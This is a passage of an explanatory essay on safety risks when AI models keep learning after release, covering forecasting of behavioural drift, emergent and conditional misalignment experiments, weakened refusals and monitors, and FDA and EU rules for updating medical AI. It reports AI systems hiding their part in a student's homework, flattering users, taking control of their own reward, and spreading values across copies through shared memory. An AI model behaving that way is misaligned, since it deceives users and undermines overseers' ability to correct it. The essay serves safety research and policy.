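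In the programmer's case, evaluators might run 1,000 copies of the coding assistant in a sandbox with 1,000 simulated programmers for a simulated year. If three copies stopped refusing to write malware, the evaluators would have a rough estimate of the risk and three histories to study. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how realistic the simulated programmers were, and they may complain about different things than real programmers do.

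Switching learning off keeps the tests from becoming part of the training. Chan and Barez both warn about that risk, because a system that learns from being tested may get better at passing the tests without getting safer. The system may also recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

The sandbox would also supply the data for a predictive monitor. Each example would contain a copy's state, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators later measured. A program could learn from many such examples to predict the profile of a copy in real use. Its probabilities need to be calibrated, so that about 10% of the copies to which it assigns a 10% risk develop the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example, by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its input. Pacchiardi and colleagues have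 not built a monitor for changing weights, and their paper is a proposal without experiments.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) makes a similar case for robots. A robot that decides which tasks to attempt also decides what it learns from, and its body may change along with its software. Tests of how the robot changes over time therefore have to cover physical safety too.

### Why a forecast may fail

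Pacchiardi and colleagues take two possible obstacles from the mathematics of dynamical systems, meaning systems that change over time according to a rule. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies differ by $\delta_0$ at the start, the difference after $n$ updates is roughly

$$\delta_n = \delta_0\,e^{\lambda n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate of growth. Suppose the difference doubles with every update and evaluators can measure a copy's tendency to within 0.001. After seven updates, the error has grown to more than 0.1. Measuring ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about three updates. Weather forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon for the same reason, although meteorologists know the governing equations well.

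The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states or groups of states that it settles into, depending on where it starts. Suppose an assistant flatters the user in a share $p$ of its answers. At each update, the new share is the probability that at least two of three recent answers were flattering:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

An assistant that starts out flattering in 45% of its answers does so in only 0.1% after eight updates, while one that starts at 55% reaches 99.9%. If every copy in the sandbox started below 50%, evaluators would conclude that flattery dies out by itself. Users who reward flattery could make it even harder for a copy that flatters in nearly every answer to stop.

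One pair of copies that drift apart exponentially is enough to show chaos, and one unexpected outcome reveals another attractor. But no number of runs without surprises can rule out either, because the next user may put a copy in a state that never came up in the sandbox. Randomness can push a system out of a shallow attractor, but it doesn't remove the problem, because random systems can also be chaotic.

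No one yet knows whether language models that learn in use are chaotic or have harmful attractors. The closest evidence in the earlier cases is mixed. Su and Zhang failed to predict which facts a model would forget, but they could identify a group of facts that survived every test run. This suggests that finding cautious limits within which a behaviour is safe may be easier than predicting exactly how it will change.

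Developers can also try to make systems easier to predict. A contractive update rule shrinks the differences between copies that have the same experiences. If every update halves the difference, a gap of 0.1 falls below 0.001 after seven updates. A developer could also stop a system from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. These measures are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that some developers will not adopt them without regulation.

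They also argue that output filters are not enough, because filters can block clearly harmful answers but may miss a new tendency or detect it too late. A filter may miss flattery, for example, because each flattering answer looks harmless. Some researchers prefer traditional online learning, where they can run every test after each step. That works when a system learns a few well-defined tasks, but a general assistant has too many possible tasks to test and, if it learns separately for each user, too many copies.

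Another objection is that full testing is already impossible, because users can build new kinds of agents around a frozen model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, and think the same methods would help with that problem. They also concede that it may be impossible to design a general system without chaos or multiple attractors, but argue that only experiments can settle the question.

### How values might change in use

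Safety researchers worry most about failures that involve what a system tries to achieve. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways a model's goals and values might change after release. The support for them ranges from experiments to argument alone.

The first is training that developers did not choose. A company can remove tasks that reward dishonesty before release, but a system that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their pay depends on billable hours. There is some direct evidence for this. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, an assistant trained on a simulated student's reactions learned to hide its part in the homework. The GPT-4o and goblin episodes showed that rewards can have effects their designers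 did not intend.

The second is reflection that persists. Value systematisation is Richard Ngo's term for the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up believing that only total welfare matters. The essay lists several things that could prompt a model to reflect like this. Its goals may conflict, as when honesty would hurt someone, or it may face a situation for which people have no settled preferences. A change in its picture of the world could affect what it cares about. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it hopes Claude will have.

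A system that learns can keep the conclusions it reaches in one session and build on them in the next. The essay argues that working towards a goal often means asking whether some smaller goal is worth pursuing, and that this habit might spread to the larger goals. This is its reply to the objection that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without questioning the goal itself. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree, and it offers no experiment in which a deployed system changed its values in this way. In its view, some such changes would be good, such as extending moral concern to animals.

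The third way is for values to spread from one copy to another through shared memory. Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay summarises, thinks that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to influence the values of later copies. Agents can already share memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes teams of agents that pass plans and findings to one another through shared records, and several Claude Code agents can read the same instruction file. The evidence that values could spread this way is indirect. Adele Lopez documented chatbot characters, known as "spiral personas", that persuaded users to post texts that other people could use to bring the same character back. Those characters needed people to carry them from one chat to another, which shared memory would make unnecessary.

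A commenter said the essay had left out wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. The writers agreed that learning after release makes this more likely, because a developer might give the agent control over its reward, or the agent might learn enough about the reward mechanism to take control itself.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best experimental evidence that a limited lesson can change a model's broader values comes from fine-tuning before release. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure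 code did not show it either if the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, so the apparent intention behind the answers seems to have mattered.

A system that learns from its users would probably receive bad examples mixed in with many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on such mixtures, combining insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the programming tasks in the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

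| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

An evaluator who asked only the plain questions would have passed nearly all of these models. With the code format, misaligned answers appeared even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

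The trigger can be an ordinary subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The teaching example was also less safe than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar classroom explanation.

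Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples removed most of the misalignment from a GPT-4o model that had been trained only on insecure code. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers in the code format were still misaligned. At that rate, an evaluator who collected 100 answers in the code format would miss the problem two times out of three.

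*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning as well as after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is the method Cursor uses on its users' reactions. Emergent misalignment can also appear early in training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model gave misaligned answers 30.0% of the time after a quarter of its fine-tuning and 27.7% at the end, so testing only at the end would have caught the problem late.

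These experiments only approximate learning in use. The researchers chose harmful data and trained on it all at once, whereas a deployed system would learn gradually from its own answers. Training on a model's own answers may reduce the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for them. When later given that instruction, the model produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had been trained on its own answers and 22% if the training answers came from another model. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reduce the effect much.

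### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers now give a model most of its safety training after it has acquired its general abilities. They then test it and release it with fixed weights, so no later training can undo the result. A system that keeps learning in use lacks this protection, because what it learns after release comes later than its safety training and can overwrite it.

Even training on harmless data can severely weaken a model's refusals. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Before this training, about 2% of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request) succeeded. Afterwards, 20% to 60% did, depending on the model. A safety report written before this training would have greatly understated how vulnerable every one of these models became to jailbreaks.

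Barez therefore wants test reports to state how long their results remain valid and what should trigger a new test. Regulators already approve some planned changes to medical devices in advance. Realistic tests will also be harder to set up for a system with months of stored experience. An evaluator can invent a memory of the same length, but the LessWrong essay points out that it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up during real use.

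Filtering the training data is also less useful for a system that keeps learning. A developer can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, before training. A frozen model can still process such material in its input, but only a limited amount in one session. A system that keeps learning could accumulate it piece by piece after release. An attacker could also spread harmful examples over many conversations, where they are harder to notice than in a fine-tuning service, which lets the provider check the whole dataset at once.

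Monitors have a similar weakness, because developers calibrate them on the version they release. A program that checks the model's written reasoning for warning signs may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to handle correctly, or miss a fault that appears in a new kind of reasoning.

One answer is to let the monitor learn too. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a system that revises its safety rules from experience and, after 512 tasks, also starts retraining the model that judges risk. Over 1,024 tasks, the system's rate of unsafe outcomes was 10.05% lower than the best alternative's, and the agent completed more tasks. But a monitor that keeps learning also differs from the version its developers tested, so it needs its own checks.

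### Keeping updates readable and small

The LessWrong essay considers all these risks much worse if the updates are unreadable and unlimited. Stored notes are readable, so a filter can examine what the system has kept. They may also reveal something about the system's values, since a monitor can see what it chose to remember. A system that remembers its past actions can also explain them better, if it is honest.

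Text has a disadvantage here, because an agent can copy a file of notes to another system far more easily than it can copy a large model. If Byrnes is right that open-ended learning requires changing the weights, notes may also be too limited for difficult research.

Developers can also limit weight updates. In the experiments on persona subspaces, 0.024% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data when a filter restricted the updates during training, compared with 25.3% without the filter. However, developers can apply such a filter only to a fault they have already learned to recognise inside the model.

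The essay also suggests repeating character training, which aims to give a model stable values and manner. A company could do a little of this training every day before releasing the updated model, in a loop like the one Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor. Cursor's published loop includes automated tests but no character training.

When the researchers in the chemistry experiment mixed 3,000 old safety examples into the 60,000 new ones, jailbreaks again succeeded only about 2% of the time. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that a model regains weakened safety behaviour faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training leaves a trace. Chan considers it too expensive to keep repeating a large model's full post-training, but these results suggest that repeating a small part of it may be enough. It is unknown whether this would still hold after a thousand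 rounds.

Developers could also correct faults sooner in a system that keeps learning. If it behaves badly in a new situation, its developer could retrain it within hours instead of adding another instruction to the system prompt. The OpenAI study found that small amounts of harmless data could reverse emergent misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with values. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can still misbehave in contexts that resemble the original bad data, even when it looks repaired everywhere else, so a developer should repeat the test in those contexts.

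Such repeated tests would need to use few resources. Barez hopes that researchers will identify the internal features that make a model refuse. If there were 50, a program could check them all after every batch of updates, possibly before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model.

Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent when a detail that should not matter changes. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Likewise, a coding assistant should choose the same package tool when the programmer rewords her request, whichever tool the team currently uses. The method would not catch an assistant that is consistently wrong. Chan writes that nobody had yet applied it to systems that keep learning, and she doubts that it would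 be enough by itself.

The LessWrong writers think AI companies are unlikely to release a system to the public whose weights can change without limit. They expect companies to keep such systems for internal use and trusted partners, and to regularly give the public fixed snapshots that evaluators have tested. Competition could change this, especially if open models that learn freely turn out to be much more capable.

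## Rules for medical devices that keep learning

Regulators of medical devices can already approve changes to an AI model in advance. In the United States, the maker of a device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change, so a maker that retrained every few months might have to apply each time. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker describes its intended changes in the plan when it applies for authorisation. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

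### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail the three parts a plan should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker should also state how often updates will come, whether they will be automatic or manual, and whether every copy of the device will get the same update.

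The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker should keep the test data away from anyone developing the model and set the passing scores in advance. The maker should also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a version fails, the maker does not release it and records the failure. The maker may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan.

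The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Changes that each look beneficial can do harm together, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

All this is advice, so a maker can propose a different approach. But once the FDA has approved a plan, departing from it generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

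### Changes outside the plan

Planned changes must keep a device within its intended use, and normally also within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a maker retrains a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The new version keeps its accuracy and, unexpectedly, can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new authorisation to offer this as a feature, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

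A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker carries it out differently than the plan describes. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. That requires a new application too. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also says in its summary of the current edition that the maker must follow the plan exactly.

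The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, but it regards them as more complex and suggests limiting how far the updates can go. In all six of its examples, the maker tests a change before releasing it. For updates that differ between hospitals or patients, the maker should explain which local conditions justify the difference, and the labelling should cover site-specific changes. The ventilator software, for instance, could adapt to a particular group of patients at each hospital. Such a version may suit those patients better, but one hospital provides fewer cases for testing it.

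### An invented example: screening for eye disease

Suppose a company sells a model that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model every quarter on new photographs from the same type of camera. It tests each version on a fixed set of patients, including 1,000 with retinopathy. A new version must find at least 88% of the cases in each of three age groups and must not produce more false alarms than the original.

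| Version | Under 50 (300 cases) | 50 to 69 (500 cases) | 70 and over (200 cases) | All cases | Can the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 92% | 90% | 91.3% | Already in use |
| First quarter | 92% | 93% | 91% | 92.3% | Yes |
| Second quarter | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92.4% | No |

The second quarter's version finds the most cases overall, but the company cannot release it because it misses too many in the oldest group.

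Chance also affects the result. A version that would find 86% of cases among older patients in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of reaching 88% on a test with 200 cases. If the company tried four such versions and their results varied independently, at least one would pass about two times in three. The FDA asks makers who reuse a test set how they will keep their developers from learning too much about it. The company could allow itself one attempt per quarter, or collect more cases. With 2,000 cases in the oldest group, each version's chance of passing would fall below 1%.

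The FDA also asks whether a maker has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, but does not prescribe them. Suppose the company must withdraw a version that finds fewer than 85% of cases in actual use. Missed cases are hard to count because the clinic has told those patients that they are healthy. Suppose also that 5% of patients have the disease and the model correctly clears 90% of the healthy ones. Then 1,000 cleared patients include about 6 missed cases if the model finds 90% of cases, and about 12 if it finds 80%. Specialists would have to re-examine a few thousand cleared patients to tell these two rates apart reliably.

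Waiting for incident reports would not be enough to catch a gradual loss of accuracy. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture such a loss, because it does not count as an adverse event.

This table shows how the plan would apply to several changes the company might want:

| Change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new photographs, with every test passed | Yes |
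| Releasing the second quarter's version for its higher overall score | No, because it failed in the oldest group |
| Testing against one nurse's judgement instead of specialists' diagnoses | No, because the plan specifies the test method |
| Accepting photographs from another camera | Only if the plan lists this change and sets a minimum image quality |
| Adjusting the model automatically at each clinic | Only if the plan describes these updates, their limits and their tests |
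| Detecting glaucoma as well | No, because this is a new use |
| Letting patients screen themselves at home | No, because this brings new users and new risks |

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents covered all the recommended elements for 72% of the plans, so outsiders cannot always see what a maker may change. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using the plans have not yet been identified.

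*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share of devices with plans for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, or 16.7%. If both counts are right, there were only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 together. But the 2024 count probably left out many devices without plans, since *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 977 authorisations from January 2023 to June 2026, an average of 279 a year.

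At least one maker has used its plan to improve a device, Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker retrained Fibresolve under the plan, which the FDA had approved with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (the share of cases it finds) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The maker also checked that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients.

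Fibresolve still has fixed weights between updates. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change in use. Afdideh and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that this was still generally true. Devices that learn continuously in use are therefore rare, if any exist.

### Testing the decision rules

Afdideh and colleagues built a system that decides after each round of retraining whether a new model is fit for release. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and checked every version on the same 4,067 patients. The system rejects a model with a sensitivity below 65%. It sends a model to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 66% or more than 1.5 percentage points below the original's. These are some of the results:

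| Round | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the original model | 72.3% | 93.3% | Approve |
| 7, after training on data that included another hospital's | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review |
| 9, after a batch of clean data | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve |
| 10, after training on deliberately corrupted data | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject |

Round 7 shows the value of comparing each version with the original, since its sensitivity of 70.2% was well above the fixed minimum. The approval of round 9 is more doubtful. The model found more cases of sepsis but raised false alarms for 14.4% of patients without it, compared with 6.7% originally. The system approved it because specificity only had to reach 60%. Afdideh and colleagues say their thresholds are illustrative, and the FDA specifically asks makers how they will prevent a gain in sensitivity from lowering specificity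 too much.

A separate alarm alerts users when the model already in use may have become unsafe. In round 10 the system rejected the new model and also raised this alarm, so there was no safe replacement for a model that might be unsafe. Returning to an earlier version may not help, because it would be used on the same changed patient population or faulty data. The eye-screening company would therefore need a rule for suspending the device.

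Afdideh and colleagues designed the later sepsis rounds to produce particular decisions, so they test the rules but don't measure how often such problems occur. In a separate test on real data, the system always detected batches of 500 or more patients from a different hospital and raised no false alarms. It checks only for changes in patients' measurements, so it would miss a change in what those measurements mean about their health.

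### The European rules

In the European Union, medical AI falls under both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act, which adds duties for high-risk systems. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements, and a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning after sale doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet.

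The exception resembles the FDA's plan but is less specific. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes, and "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the Medical Devices Regulation. Afdideh and colleagues add that the EU has no procedure equivalent to the FDA's. The eye-screening company could submit the same plan in Europe but couldn't be sure it was detailed enough.

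Article 15 of the AI Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose 100 older patients have an unusual form of retinopathy. The eye-screening model refers 80 of them to specialists, who confirm the disease, and clears the other 20. If the company counts cleared patients as healthy in the next round of training, those 20 will be mislabeled, and the next version may miss even more cases like theirs.

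A sepsis model can go wrong in the opposite direction. If doctors treat the patients it flags early enough to prevent sepsis, its correct warnings look like false alarms in the records, and retraining on those records teaches it to give fewer warnings. For the eye-screening model, re-examining a random sample of cleared patients would provide some correct labels and the evidence needed for the withdrawal rule.

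### Could general-purpose models have such plans?

The eye-screening model suits this approach because it has one task, specialists can establish the right answers, and the company can name the groups for which accuracy must not fall. Cursor's coding agent meets some of these conditions. Cursor could describe its data, rewards and tests in advance and promise not to release a version that fails. Under such a plan, adding a new kind of reward, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings, would need new approval. Reviewers could then have asked about flattery if they had thought of it.

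The developer of a general assistant that learns from each user cannot list everything its users might teach it. The developer could instead list what must stay the same, such as the assistant's refusals, and test whether it does. Even this would be difficult. A developer writing an impact assessment would probably not have predicted that training on insecure code could lead models to praise Nazis, and testing with a fixed set of ordinary questions could have missed the misalignment in some later models.

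Continual learning also poses a problem for laws on advanced AI, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). California's SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them. Once users can add abilities to a model, the computation used in its original training becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do.

Both sets of rules do cover modified models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" one, but the law doesn't define that phrase. The definition would affect how often a company that releases a version every five hours must publish a report. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address companies that modify someone else's general-purpose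 model. As a guide, such a company takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than one third of the original training computation.

Learning from one user would stay far below that limit. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its original training took $10^{25}$ operations. An update on a million tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, so a user who made one such update every day would need about 15,000 years to reach a third of the original total. But Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on only ten examples can remove a model's refusals. The European threshold only determines who has a provider's duties, so a modification far below it can still make a model unsafe.

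Responsibility is also harder to assign when users change the model. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's use gradually trains it to discriminate. The agent who caused the change may be the least able to recognise it, and the developer, which knows the most about the model, no longer controls it. The FDA's approach largely avoids this problem because the maker plans and tests the changes to its device. Changes made by users could also weaken laws that regulate how AI companies behave, since those companies would no longer make all the important changes.

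Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, checks on individual users' copies, or rules on how developers allow their models to change. He warns that monitoring each copy could seriously harm privacy, and he presents all of this as speculative. He also suggests that regulation based on models could end if each user has at least one model. That may be too pessimistic, because all the copies might still start from the same weights and learn by the same procedure, and a regulator could examine both once.

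Rules on how models may change are the most similar to the FDA's plans. Such a rule might let each copy of the programmer's coding assistant learn which package tool a team uses, if the company keeps checking that the copy still refuses to write malware. The company would have to check every copy that learns, because approving the learning procedure cannot guarantee that learning about package tools leaves the refusals unchanged.
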